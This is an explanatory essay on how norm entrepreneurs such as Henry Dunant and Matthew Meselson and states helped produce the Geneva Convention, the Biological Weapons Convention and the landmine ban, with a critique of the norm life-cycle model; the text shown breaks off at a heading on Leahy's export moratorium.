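# How individual advocates and diplomats have turned arms control and safety norms into treaties, and what the record implies for AI

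## What a norm entrepreneur is and how a norm becomes a treaty

In arms control, states agree to limit or give up weapons, usually through treaties. Three of the best known are the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), signed in 1972 and in force since 1975; the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), signed in 1993 and in force since 1997; and the Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, signed in 1997 and in force since 1999. Histories of these treaties often give a large role to a few individuals, such as a biologist who advised the White House on germ weapons, a campaigner and a foreign minister who pushed for the landmine ban, and the negotiators who made the chemical ban verifiable. Political scientists call such people norm entrepreneurs. People are again debating how much these individuals were responsible for the outcome, because some now want binding international limits on artificial intelligence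 and would like to know how such limits come about.

A norm is a shared standard of what a given actor, here usually a state, ought or ought not to do. The "ought" distinguishes it from a habit. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998) separate whether a norm exists from whether states obey it. A state can break a norm that it recognises, and it shows that recognition when its government feels obliged to explain itself. Their example is the United States, which in the 1990s kept justifying its landmines in Korea, as it would not have needed to do without a norm against mines.

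### From a text to binding law

A treaty is a written agreement, normally between states, that the parties intend to be binding under international law. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, agreements titled conventions, charters or protocols can all be treaties, while governments often choose the word "declaration" because they do not want to be bound.

Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes its wording. At a treaty conference, adoption by default takes a vote of two-thirds of the states present. Some disarmament bodies instead decide by consensus, which lets any participating state block a decision. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty, follow this rule at their meetings in Geneva. After adoption, states sign the treaty. Signing a large treaty usually commits a state only to refrain, in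 good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose while its government seeks approval at home. A state consents to be bound by the terms when it ratifies the treaty. A state that missed the signing can give the same consent later by accession.

Even then the treaty may not yet apply. It binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force, which usually requires a set number of ratifications. Some treaties also require ratification by particular states, which in effect gives each of them a veto. Many treaties have no provisions for verification, which is the declarations, inspections and monitoring that parties use to check each other's compliance.

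### Who counts as a norm entrepreneur

A norm entrepreneur is a person or group that tries to persuade others to adopt a new norm. A lobbyist typically wants a particular decision for a client and need not change anyone's idea of right conduct. An expert community gives governments the technical knowledge they need. Its members may also share values and may end up running policy, as ecologists did in the clean-up of the Mediterranean, but their influence comes from what they know. A professional negotiator acts for a government and argues for whatever it currently wants, normally under "full powers", a document naming the person who may negotiate or sign on the state's behalf. A sponsor state is a government that adopts an advocate's cause, hosts the talks and supplies a draft text.

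One person can fill more than one of these roles. The policy scholar Diane Stone distinguishes "policy entrepreneurs", who are insiders in international policy circles, from the outsiders who campaign for norms. The distinction is a useful starting point, but it doesn't always hold. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, point out that states can be norm entrepreneurs, and so can officials inside a government, even an American president.

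### Dunant and the Geneva Convention of 1864

Henry Dunant is the usual textbook case. He was a Geneva businessman with a debt-ridden company in Algeria, and in June 1859 he travelled to northern Italy hoping to plead its case to Napoleon III. He reached Castiglione on the day the French and Piedmontese armies fought the Austrians at nearby Solferino. The battle left 6,000 dead and nearly 40,000 wounded, and the French had one doctor for every thousand men. Dunant spent three days and nights tending the wounded of both sides (François Bugnion, *Birth of an idea*, 2012).

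Others had done as much on other battlefields, but Dunant then took the unusual step of writing a book and sending it to sovereigns, ministers, generals and writers. *A Memory of Solferino*, published in November 1862 with a print run of 1,600 copies, describes the wounded in detail. It proposes forming volunteer relief societies in peacetime and adopting an international convention as a basis for their work.

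Gustave Moynier, a lawyer who chaired a local charity, the Geneva Public Welfare Society, asked Dunant how he planned to carry out either proposal and found that he had not thought about it. Moynier then took the proposals to the Society's commission, which rejected them in December 1862. A month later he asked only that the Society present the ideas to a welfare congress in Berlin, and it agreed. The five-man drafting committee that followed included Dunant, Moynier and General Guillaume-Henri Dufour, who had trained the young Napoleon III as an officer cadet. At its first meeting, in February 1863, the committee declared itself permanent and international without authorisation. It became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

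Legal protection for medical staff, the central provision of the later treaty, was nearly dropped. Dunant's colleagues thought it unattainable and left it off the programme of the conference they had called for October 1863. In September, without the committee's knowledge, Dunant had a circular printed in Berlin in its name that put the neutrality of army medical services back on the programme. "We thought you were asking the impossible", Moynier told him. At the conference the committee tried not to discuss the circular, until Johan-Christian Basting, a Dutch army doctor who had translated Dunant's book, objected that neutrality was the point the governments cared about most. The delegates then recommended it.

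Because a private committee could not summon diplomats with the power to sign, Switzerland sent out invitations in June 1864, with French diplomatic support, and enclosed a draft by Moynier and Dufour. Sixteen states attended. Dunant could watch but had no right to speak or vote. Genève internationale's *The Geneva Conventions* counts twelve states that signed on 22 August, and the ICRC's *From the battle of Solferino to the eve of the First World War* (2004) lists ten that had ratified by the end of the year. The founders expected the parties to feel honour-bound to comply, and the Convention had no verification system.

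Finnemore and Sikkink trace the neutrality of medical staff in war to the efforts of one man, Dunant. Bugnion's evidence supports a narrower claim. Dunant supplied the publicity and the unauthorised circular, Moynier the organisation, and Switzerland the conference. The idea was not new either. A Neapolitan doctor, Ferdinando Palasciano, had argued for the neutrality of the wounded in 1861, and after 1863 a researcher listed 291 earlier treaties protecting field hospitals, the latest from 1800, which everyone in Geneva had forgotten. Army doctors clearly wanted the rule already, and Dunant gave them an occasion to ask for it.

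### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink built a three-stage model, the norm life cycle, from cases like this one and the campaign for women's suffrage. In their model, each stage has different actors, motives and mechanisms.

During norm emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to adopt a new norm. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain why anyone does this without reference to empathy, altruism or belief in the ideal itself. The entrepreneur's main tool is framing, which means describing an issue so that an existing moral or legal rule visibly applies to it. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress under that name because many people approve of male circumcision. When they called it "female genital mutilation" and classed it as violence against women, existing human rights norms already covered it. Some causes are easier to frame than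 others. Sikkink and Margaret Keck had argued that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread most easily across cultures, particularly when the chain from cause to injury is short. This might explain why the suffrage and anti-slavery campaigns succeeded while a temperance campaign, run by many of the same people, did not.

Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to speak from. Some build one for the purpose, as the Geneva committee did. Others work inside a standing body and are constrained by its habits. Economists at the World Bank, for example, resisted norms about basic human needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. An organisation can rarely coerce powerful states, so it mainly offers information and access to the press and decision makers. Before a norm can spread widely, its supporters usually have to write it into international rules, which define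 what counts as a violation.

The next stage is the norm cascade, in which states adopt the norm quickly, often without domestic pressure. States that have already adopted it, along with international organisations and campaign networks, socialise the others through praise and censure, sometimes backed by sanctions or rewards. States give way because they want to gain legitimacy, to conform, or to be well thought of. For example, twenty states adopted women's suffrage in the eighty-odd years to 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

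During internalisation, people come to take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Professions and bureaucracies maintain it through training and habit. Few people now debate whether an army may shoot at medics, for example, although armies sometimes do it.

The tipping point comes between emergence and cascade, when enough states back a norm for the rest to follow under international pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink offer two tentative hypotheses about it. The first is that it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. The second is that some states matter more than others, either because the norm's purpose would fail without them or because of their moral standing. Finnemore and Sikkink's landmine examples are France and Britain, which both produced mines, and South Africa, which had moral standing under Nelson Mandela.

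Their landmine figures need correcting. They write that about 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban by May 1997, and that 124 states "ratified" the treaty that December. The Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty* reports that 122 states signed at the Ottawa ceremony, along with the Holy See and two Pacific island dependencies, and that only three ratified: Canada, Ireland and Mauritius. Maresca (2009) gives 121 signatures and the same three ratifications. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Overview and Convention Text*, the treaty needed forty ratifications and then a six-month wait before it could enter into force, which it did on 1 March 1999.

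The idea of a cascade still holds, since support doubled in seven months, but it was willingness to sign that spread so quickly. Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest, in a footnote, that entry into force may be a useful proxy for the critical mass. By that measure the landmine norm reached its tipping point in 1999, more than a year after the rush of support that the tipping point is supposed to explain. The definition of a critical state is even looser. The United States refused to join and the norm spread anyway, so either the largest military power was not critical to a ban on a weapon it used, or critical states can be identified only afterwards. The threshold of a third of the world's governments is best treated as a rule of thumb for weapons that many states own, and it could mean very little for a weapon that only a handful can build.

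### What the model leaves out

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle runs one way and ends at internalisation. They say that many norms fail, but they mean before the tipping point. *Death to Norms* (2012), on the scholars' blog Duck of Minerva, describes how Ryder McKeown added a phase of "norm regress", with American revisionism over torture as his example. Wayne Sandholtz went further and replaced the one-way sequence with cycles. In his history of wartime plunder, armies looted conquered countries freely until 1815, when the victors over Napoleon reversed the rule. The Nazis broke the new rule, and the Allies restored it in a stronger form. The landmine norm has also begun to weaken. *Ottawa Treaty*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, records that Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty. All these cases fit the three-stage model as long as the last stage is not treated as permanent.

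A more awkward objection is that Finnemore and Sikkink generalised from existing studies, which mostly covered norms that won. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, calls the result selection bias and finds a "linear-progress assumption" in much of the early work. Later scholars studied failures. Rodger Payne examined the campaign for global labour standards, which lost largely because governments in poorer countries reframed the proposal as protectionism by the rich. Amitav Acharya found that south-east Asian states adapted one imported security norm to their own customs, but that another failed to take hold because it clashed with their rule against interfering in each other's affairs. Carmen Wunderlich addressed a different bias, the literature's focus on liberal causes, and concluded that Iran behaves in many respects like a norm entrepreneur.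 This work helps explain why norms fail, but it does not provide a success rate, and the one-third estimate still rests on norms that spread.

Acharya's case also shows that states change a norm as they adopt it, as the 1864 conference did. French delegates would not sign a text that mentioned volunteer nurses, so the conference left the nurses out of the text and agreed to count them as part of the army medical corps.

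The early model also largely left out people who defend the existing rule. Bloomfield calls them norm antipreneurs and argues that they start with an advantage. An entrepreneur has to show both that the existing rule does harm and that a workable replacement exists, while a defender only has to rebut one of those claims. Consensus requirements, vetoes and special majorities also favour the status quo.

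The whaling dispute shows how a supermajority rule favors the side defending the status quo. The International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits only by a three-quarters vote. Opponents of whaling brought in new members, raising the total from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, and won a moratorium. Japan, which had been defending the existing limits, then needed a three-quarters vote to overturn the moratorium. By 2015 the commission had 89 members, split about evenly, and Bloomfield estimated that Japan needed some 45 new allies. If every member voted, it would have needed nearly 90. Japan never gained enough allies, and in 2019 it left the commission and resumed commercial whaling.

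Defenders do lose, most often after a shock, meaning a sudden public event that changes what governments are willing to do. But a shock alone is seldom enough. Jeffrey Legro, whose work Bloomfield draws on, found that a discredited rule usually survives unless a credible replacement with some support is already available. Entrepreneurs can also try a forum change, which means moving negotiations from a blocked body to one where willing states can proceed. The landmine campaigners and their allies did this when they left the CCW.

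### The official who calculates

A defence minister might press for a worldwide ban on a weapon only because the minister's own country has better ones and the weapon would be dangerous in the hands of poorer rivals. Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 partly reflected this reasoning. If the definition of a norm entrepreneur requires empathy or conviction, such a minister does not qualify, even if many governments come to support the ban.

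That seems the wrong result, and motive is a poor test. Dunant later told a British audience that concern for the wounded had taken him to Italy, but he had gone there to see an emperor about his mills. Finnemore and Sikkink describe entrepreneurs as highly calculating in their methods, and they accept that following a norm can be self-interested. A better test is what the person tries to do. A minister who sets out to persuade other governments that no state ought to have a weapon is promoting a norm, whatever the private reasons, while one who only scraps the national stockpile has made a policy. The reasons still matter to anyone relying on the minister as an ally, because support based on self-interest can end when those interests change.

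## Scientists inside government and the ban on biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, began working in 1963 to get the United States out of germ warfare, and did most of the work in private. Unlike Dunant, who had published a book, Meselson wrote papers for officials he knew, above all Henry Kissinger, who became President Richard Nixon's national security adviser in 1969. Nixon renounced biological weapons that November, and the BWC followed. The declassified records only partly support accounts that trace Nixon's decisions directly to Meselson's papers.

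Biological weapons spread living organisms, such as anthrax bacteria, to make people, animals or crops ill. Chemical weapons, such as nerve gas, poison their victims directly and cannot multiply. The United States had both in the 1960s, and its officials usually grouped them as "CBW". The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using either in war but not making or storing them, and the U.S. Senate had never approved it.

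### Meselson's route to Kissinger

In the summer of 1963 the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in Washington hired six academics for their ideas. One was Meselson, whose friend Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, had recommended him. As Meselson recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, the agency assigned him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about them and asked for something closer to chemistry and biology. When he visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland, a colonel showed him a seven-storey building with fake windows and said it was for making anthrax spores. Meselson asked why the Army wanted them, and the colonel said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

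Meselson thought the low price of biological weapons was the best reason for the United States to stop developing them. The United States was one of the few countries that could afford nuclear weapons, so it gained from strategic weapons staying expensive. A cheap weapon that could kill a city's population would give weaker states some of the same power, and they would learn how to build it from American research. An official could accept this argument without objecting to germ warfare on moral grounds.

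The argument depends on American restraint influencing other governments, since a poor state might develop germ weapons anyway. Meselson replied, in an argument he set out fully only in 1970, that the United States could at least avoid pioneering the technology. It could also deprive weapons advocates abroad of the claim that the other side was already developing such weapons.

Little happened at first. The agency's director asked McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, to take up the subject, and Bundy handed it back. Then West Germany's defence minister asked for authority to release American chemical weapons stored on German soil. The request went to a cabinet-level committee, and officials who had ignored Meselson's papers began to read them.

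He also helped to organise a petition that reached President Lyndon Johnson's White House in February 1967. It asked for a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons, a pledge never to use either first, and an end to the use of anti-personnel and anti-crop chemicals in Vietnam. More than 5,000 scientists signed it, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), which describes it more narrowly as opposing any future development of biological warfare. Johnson's officials discussed a no-first-use pledge, but he never issued one.

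Meselson and Kissinger became friends over lunch at Harvard, where Kissinger had an office next to the biology building. From 1966 Meselson attended Kissinger's monthly arms control seminar. After Nixon named Kissinger to the White House post, they ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson promised him some papers.

Meselson treated the rest as an experiment and wrote a protocol on a yellow pad. The steps included staying in close contact with Kissinger and reaching Congress through the young assistants who drafted speeches and bills. He also got to know Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, who had him brief the committee in secret in the spring of 1969. In the published version of that testimony, Meselson asked for an overall policy from which decisions about particular weapons could follow.

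He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a lethal organism from space, and Kissinger told him it had made a big impression on Nixon. But the novel probably did not prompt the policy review. The Meselson CBW Archive at Harvard dates Kissinger's thank-you letter to 23 June 1969, almost four weeks after the review had begun.

### The review of 1969

The incidents that drew public attention involved nerve gas. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Skull Valley, Utah, after a jet sprayed nerve agent over the nearby Dugway Proving Ground in an Army test. The deaths became a national story early in 1969, when a television documentary covered them and Richard McCarthy, a congressman from Buffalo, began to question the whole programme. Many people were already angry about the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

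The formal review started with Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary. On 30 April he wrote to Kissinger recommending that the National Security Council study the subject at once, because he expected criticism to grow. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) reproduces the memo and the replies. Kissinger's aide Morton Halperin supported the idea, Kissinger agreed on 9 May, and the study order went out on 28 May. The council's staff told Kissinger that the country had no coherent policy on these weapons.

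Laird supervised the study closely. During the summer he told his staff to stop saying "CBW", because the term lumped together two separate programmes. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the records, quotes his handwritten note reminding an assistant secretary that "I requested this study".

On 8 July nerve agent leaked at an American depot on Okinawa, the Japanese island that the United States then administered, and exposed 23 soldiers and a civilian. The leak revealed that the United States kept chemical weapons there, which embarrassed it in front of an ally. This added to the pressure for a decision, but the review had already begun six weeks earlier. On 10 July, at the disarmament conference in Geneva, Britain presented a draft treaty banning biological weapons alone, and the American government had to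 take a position on it.

Scientists supplied much of the case for renunciation. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, finished its own study that summer and recommended renouncing all offensive biological warfare, ending procurement and destroying the stocks. In July the Salk Institute and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences held a one-day meeting on the subject with 29 biologists, lawyers, physicists and others. Slater (1969), the Salk Institute's president, reported on the meeting in a letter to Kissinger. The letter began "Dear Henry" and noted that Kissinger knew most of the participants well, so Meselson was evidently not his only channel to the scientists.

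The Pentagon submitted its contribution late, and Kissinger extended the deadline to October. On 22 October Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, urged Kissinger to finish quickly and to publicise any renunciation widely, because years of confused policy had left the public cynical. Minutes from the Nixon Library (2019) show that on 30 October the review group sent the draft report back with instructions to treat biological and chemical warfare separately and to add the British treaty as an issue for decision.

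### Why the Joint Chiefs gave way

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of the council's meeting on 18 November and the paper Kissinger gave Nixon for it. The paper listed four options for biological weapons: keep a full capability, keep only agents that incapacitate, confine the programme to offensive and defensive research, or confine it to defence. Kissinger and every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) supported the defence-only option.

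His paper set out the case for limiting the programme to research. The reasons were that nuclear weapons already deterred a germ attack, that biological weapons were uncertain in their effects, that using them first could escalate a war and would offend international opinion, and that research would protect the country from technological surprise. Meselson's argument about cheap weapons for weak states was not among them, and nobody raised it in the recorded discussion, so if it influenced Nixon, it did so outside the meeting.

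General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, opened by arguing for keeping the weapons. He said the programme cost about $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. The production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start up within 30 days, but if it closed, restarting it would take two or three years. He also argued that the United States could not verify what its enemies had, and that being unable to respond in kind would be a catastrophe.

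DuBridge questioned whether biological weapons were useful for retaliation, since an attack might take two weeks to become apparent and the response two more weeks to work. Philip Farley of the arms control agency welcomed limiting the program to research but wanted to examine the British draft's arrangements for inspection and complaints. The State Department's expert had advised Secretary of State William Rogers to back Laird, and Rogers remarked that there was not much disagreement in the room.

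Laird said that biological weapons had no deterrent value and that the United States should renounce them. He wanted to save its chemical weapons, which he argued the country needed as a deterrent and was close to losing. He said that people who opposed germ warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare too. Separating the two programmes would let the administration give up only the biological one, which nobody could defend in public.

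By then Wheeler had already retreated. "We don't feel as strongly about BW as about CW," he told Nixon, and he asked only for a minimal programme of defensive research. His reasons are not in the minutes but are fairly easy to infer. His own civilian chief and every other agency opposed him. The germ stockpile was small (he measured it in pounds, not tons), and Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick had great trouble getting any of the services to buy its weapons. In return, the Chiefs kept what they cared about more, including the chemical stocks in Germany.

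On 25 November, Nixon announced that the United States would give up all methods of biological warfare, destroy its stocks and confine research to defence. It would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals, but it would keep its chemical weapons for retaliation. Nixon also said that he would send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate and that he supported the aims of the British draft. Wampler places the announcement at Fort Detrick, but the editors' account in the official documents describes Nixon speaking to the press after a White House breakfast for members of Congress.

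Nixon called the weapons unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable. Test reports suggested otherwise, the journalist David Hoffman told Meselson in an exchange of emails (Hoffman 2010, *nixon decision of 1969*). According to those reports, by 1969 the military had spread live agents over as much as 7,000 square kilometres and delivered infectious doses from a fast aircraft. The physicist Richard Garwin told Hoffman that the science advisers had seen all the results, but Meselson doubted that Nixon had paid the tests much attention. The reports may have been too optimistic, since 12 of the 30 tables used to estimate casualties contained errors, some of them tenfold. Still, *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a programme that had finally reached fruition after 25 years, so technical failure is a poor explanation for ending it.

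### The toxin decision of February 1970

Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, such as botulinum toxin from a bacterium or ricin from the castor bean. Like chemicals, toxins do not reproduce. But in 1970 the only practical way to make them in quantity was to grow the organisms that produce them, in the kind of facility Nixon had just promised to stop using for weapons. The small American stock consisted of about 23,000 cartridges loaded with botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin, and research samples.

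In December Michael Guhin, the aide who handled the subject for Kissinger, recommended treating toxins as chemicals and judging them by their usefulness. DuBridge, who had pressed for the November decision, also thought they were chemicals. Kissinger ordered a new study on 31 December, which produced three options:

- **Keep toxins.** The military could develop, produce and stockpile them by any method.
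- **Keep only synthetic toxins.** It could produce those that chemists could make without living organisms, and do defensive research on the rest.
- **Renounce toxins.** It could do defensive research only, whatever the method of production.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins, Laird wanted to keep the synthetic ones, and the State Department wanted to renounce them all.

That January, Meselson sent Kissinger a paper titled *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson, 1970). He conceded that textbooks disagreed about the definition and argued that the government should start from its objectives instead. He first compared toxins with the nerve agents that the Army already had. Many toxins acted slowly, and a mask was enough to stop them. Nerve agents also attacked through the skin, so enemy troops had to wear cumbersome suits, and the main value of chemical retaliation was to slow down a protected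 enemy. Better toxins might cover the same ground with less weight, but the saving would be modest, because a chemical war in Europe would need only some tens of tons of nerve agent munitions a day, while American forces in Vietnam were using thousands of tons of munitions of all kinds.

He then repeated the argument he had been making since 1963. Toxins could cover large areas cheaply, so they would appeal to countries that had no nuclear weapons and were reluctant to use germs. The United States could afford to fight with conventional munitions, so it would be worse off if such countries adopted toxins. He added that giving up toxins would let the United States demilitarise Pine Bluff and open most of the work at Fort Detrick, which would make the November renunciation more convincing abroad.

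The paper is also a good example of framing. Meselson pointed out that bacteria make toxins that cause many of the symptoms of bacterial disease. This description brought toxin weapons under the rule Nixon had just announced, that nobody should use disease as a weapon. Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer, asks in exasperation in a note on the minutes how officials could fail to understand that toxins do not create disease. He is right that a toxin cannot infect anyone, but tetanus and diphtheria do their harm largely through toxins, so Meselson was not using "disease" much more broadly than usual.

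The last section of Meselson's paper dealt with the president's authority and credibility. It quoted a *Washington Post* editorial of 9 January, which said Nixon could scarcely have "renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism". The line reached the White House through Meselson's paper, and an official later remembered it as Meselson's own. In the Statecraft interview Meselson credits the editorial writer but misremembers "typhoid" as "nerve gas", which would spoil the point because Nixon had not renounced nerve gas.

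Kissinger's review group met on 29 January. He asked what a toxin was, how it differed from nerve gas, and what anyone would use it for. He reasoned that since the United States had renounced first use, it would use toxins only against an enemy who had already used them and would therefore be wearing masks. He also asked whether keeping toxins would in effect nullify the November decision. Vincent McRae of the White House science office worried about getting back into biological production "by the back door". Frank Shakespeare, who ran the government's information agency, expected a public relations disaster.

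Even so, Kissinger leaned towards keeping the option of synthetic toxins. He objected that a full renunciation would require officials to check that no chemical in the arsenal also occurred in nature. Meselson suspects that he wanted to avoid a fight with Laird. Kissinger later changed his recommendation to full renunciation. Meselson says this happened on the last evening, at Nixon's retreat in Key Biscayne, Florida. In his account, the decision paper still favoured the synthetic option when Kissinger telephoned Doty to ask for a copy of Meselson's paper. Doty could not find his copy. Late that night Kissinger rang again to say that they had found their own and that Nixon had decided to give up toxins however they were made.

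The White House announced the decision on 14 February. By July, Laird had a plan to halve the biological research budget of about $20 million a year and to destroy stocks that included 220 pounds of anthrax.

### Who deserves the credit

Statecraft's introduction says that Nixon ended toxin research "because of one man", Meselson. The Nixon Foundation treats the renunciation as Nixon's achievement and Meselson as the scientist Kissinger happened to meet. Both accounts omit Laird. Wampler gives weight to public criticism, which the Vietnam War had intensified, and calls Meselson a key critic. He also finds that officials inside the administration were thinking along similar lines. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, so those can't settle who deserves credit.

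The evidence suggests that Laird influenced the November decision more than Meselson did. Laird asked for the review, insisted that it treat biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and deprived the Joint Chiefs of their strongest potential ally by not siding with them. Meselson acknowledged in his emails to Hoffman that even the defense secretary's office had told Nixon there was little need for biological weapons. He contributed less directly, by helping to organise scientific opinion from the 1967 petition onward and keeping the subject in front of Kissinger and the Senate.

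Public anger also mattered, because it led the government to review its policy in 1969. But it doesn't explain why Nixon gave up biological weapons in particular, since the sheep deaths, the Okinawa leak and the use of tear gas in Vietnam all involved chemicals, and he kept the chemical weapons. That choice followed from Laird's sorting. Nixon enjoyed the credit. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary on the day of the announcement that Nixon had boasted that Johnson could never have achieved it.

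Meselson has a much better claim to credit for the toxin decision. The Joint Chiefs, the defense secretary and, until late in the process, Kissinger all opposed the policy that won, and the president's science adviser and Kissinger's own aide had both classed toxins as chemicals. According to Meselson, Kissinger told him that only the section on the president's credibility had mattered to Nixon. But Meselson was recalling this remark more than fifty years later when Statecraft recorded his account, and his memory is sometimes wrong. He told Statecraft that Britain had wanted to keep toxins out of the treaty, whereas his own 1970 paper records that the British were willing to add them. Shakespeare and McRae had also made the credibility argument in the meeting, and the State Department already supported his position. Meselson most likely strengthened a case that others were also making, while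 the decision could still go either way.

### The British draft and the treaty of 1972

The treaty began as a British proposal. In Geneva in July 1968, Fred Mulley, the Foreign Office minister responsible for disarmament, proposed that governments deal with biological weapons first and leave chemical ones for later. He worked on the idea with Ronald Hope-Jones, who headed the ministry's disarmament department. Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale, and several governments regarded their stocks as a deterrent that they would give up only under inspection. Few relied on biological weapons in this way. Britain had abandoned its offensive biological programme in the 1950s, so it had none to give up.

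Mulley presented the full draft on 10 July 1969. It prohibited the use, production and possession of biological weapons, and it provided for investigations under United Nations auspices but not for routine inspections. The British had accepted from the start that a ban on these weapons could not be verified in the usual sense, and they argued that the alternative was to do nothing.

Many governments disliked separating biological from chemical weapons. The Soviet Union and its allies proposed a joint ban in September 1969, and several non-aligned states feared that a separate treaty would make chemical weapons look legitimate. Nixon's renunciation brought powerful American support to the British draft. His decision on toxins also changed the draft's contents, because the United States could now propose adding them to the ban. The talks still remained deadlocked until 30 March 1971, when the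 Soviet Union changed its position and submitted a draft covering only biological weapons.

American and Soviet negotiators then settled most of the text between themselves and submitted identical drafts on 5 August. They dropped the ban on use, leaving that to the Geneva Protocol, and replaced the British investigation procedure with a right to complain to the UN Security Council, where either superpower could veto action. In return for the split, the parties promised to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in December 1971, and it opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", the position Meselson had argued for in 1970.

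American ratification took nearly three more years. State Department historians note that the Senate approved neither the BWC nor the Geneva Protocol in Nixon's first term. Approval stalled because Nixon insisted that the Protocol allowed tear gas and herbicides in war, and Fulbright's committee would not accept that interpretation. Meselson had written a paper on the Protocol for Kissinger in September 1969, and in 1970 he led a scientific study of herbicides in Vietnam. In late 1974 President Gerald Ford's administration agreed to renounce most first use of tear gas and herbicides in war, and the Senate approved both treaties that December. The BWC entered into force on 26 March 1975.

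### What unilateral renunciation did to verification

Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return, which made the decision quick but weakened the American case for inspection. Kissinger's paper for the November meeting described the problem only for chemical weapons. Some officials had argued that giving those up unilaterally would throw away "a valuable bargaining counter" in arms control talks. The same was true of biological weapons, but few people in Washington thought they were worth much in negotiations.

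After the renunciation, the United States had no programme left to trade for Soviet inspections and less reason to insist on them. If nuclear weapons deterred a germ attack, a Soviet violation would not leave the country defenceless, so an unverified treaty seemed a tolerable risk. Kissinger had advised Nixon to support the British draft on condition that questions such as verification were resolved. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the formal order signed by Kissinger and dated 25 November, associated the United States with the draft's principles and objectives and left its specific provisions for later study.

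Inspection would have been difficult in any case. At the toxin meeting, Kissinger asked whether the other side could tell defensive research from offensive research. Admiral Frank Vannoy of the Joint Chiefs' staff answered that it could not without fairly full inspection. Neither superpower was likely to open its laboratories that far in 1971, so harder American bargaining might have produced no treaty. But nobody had the means to check compliance with the treaty they did get, and the Soviet Union signed it and secretly kept a large weapons programme.

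The United States did not fully enforce Nixon's order. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small store of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in apparent violation of the president's decisions.

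## A campaign, a foreign minister and the ban on landmines

The two superpowers had largely written the BWC, but a group of mostly small and middle-sized states wrote the Mine Ban Treaty, which a coalition of charities had demanded. They finished it in 1997 over American objections and without Russia, China or India. Most of the credit usually goes to Jody Williams, the American who coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), and Lloyd Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister.

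An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when a person steps on, touches or comes near it. Professional armies mostly laid mines to guard positions or steer attackers into their fire. In the civil wars of the 1970s and 1980s, militias and badly trained armies in countries such as Cambodia and Angola laid them around villages and fields, often without recording where. Some laid mines to drive people off the land or stop refugees from coming home. The mines stayed live after the fighting ended.

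### Six organisations and a fax machine

In late 1991 Bobby Muller, a paralysed Marine veteran who ran the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, and Thomas Gebauer, director of the German relief organisation Medico International, agreed to start a worldwide campaign for a ban. Both organisations helped rehabilitate people disabled by mines. Muller's foundation hired Williams, who had spent the 1980s working on Central America, to build the coalition. Four more organisations joined them for the formal launch in October 1992. *Walking Together or Divided Agenda* (Brem and Rutherford, 2001) describes the expertise of each: Handicap International fitted artificial limbs, the Mines Advisory Group cleared mines, Human Rights Watch investigated abuses, and Physicians for Human Rights combined medicine with human rights work.

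The Red Cross had already questioned the legality of mines in the 1970s, and an American refugee organisation had called for a ban in Senate testimony in January 1991. *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, a history on the Nobel Prize website, describes several groups and individuals starting to discuss a joint effort at about the same time. Muller and Gebauer contributed money and a full-time organiser.

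The campaign had no secretariat or central office. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, says this was deliberate, because a headquarters would have let the member organisations leave the work to someone else. They met regularly to agree on a plan, and each then lobbied its own government in whatever way suited the country. Coordinating this took constant communication, which in the early years was by telephone and fax. Faxes were new enough that people answered them sooner than letters. E-mail, which popular accounts of the campaign often credit, replaced the fax fully only in 1996, and campaigners used it mostly among themselves. Williams thinks face-to-face meetings did more to win over diplomats. The campaign also often heard about a change in one government's policy before other governments did, which gave diplomats a reason to call.

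Between 40 and 70 organisations attended the campaign's first conference, in London in 1993, and more than 350 attended the one in Cambodia two years later.

### Leahy's export moratorium

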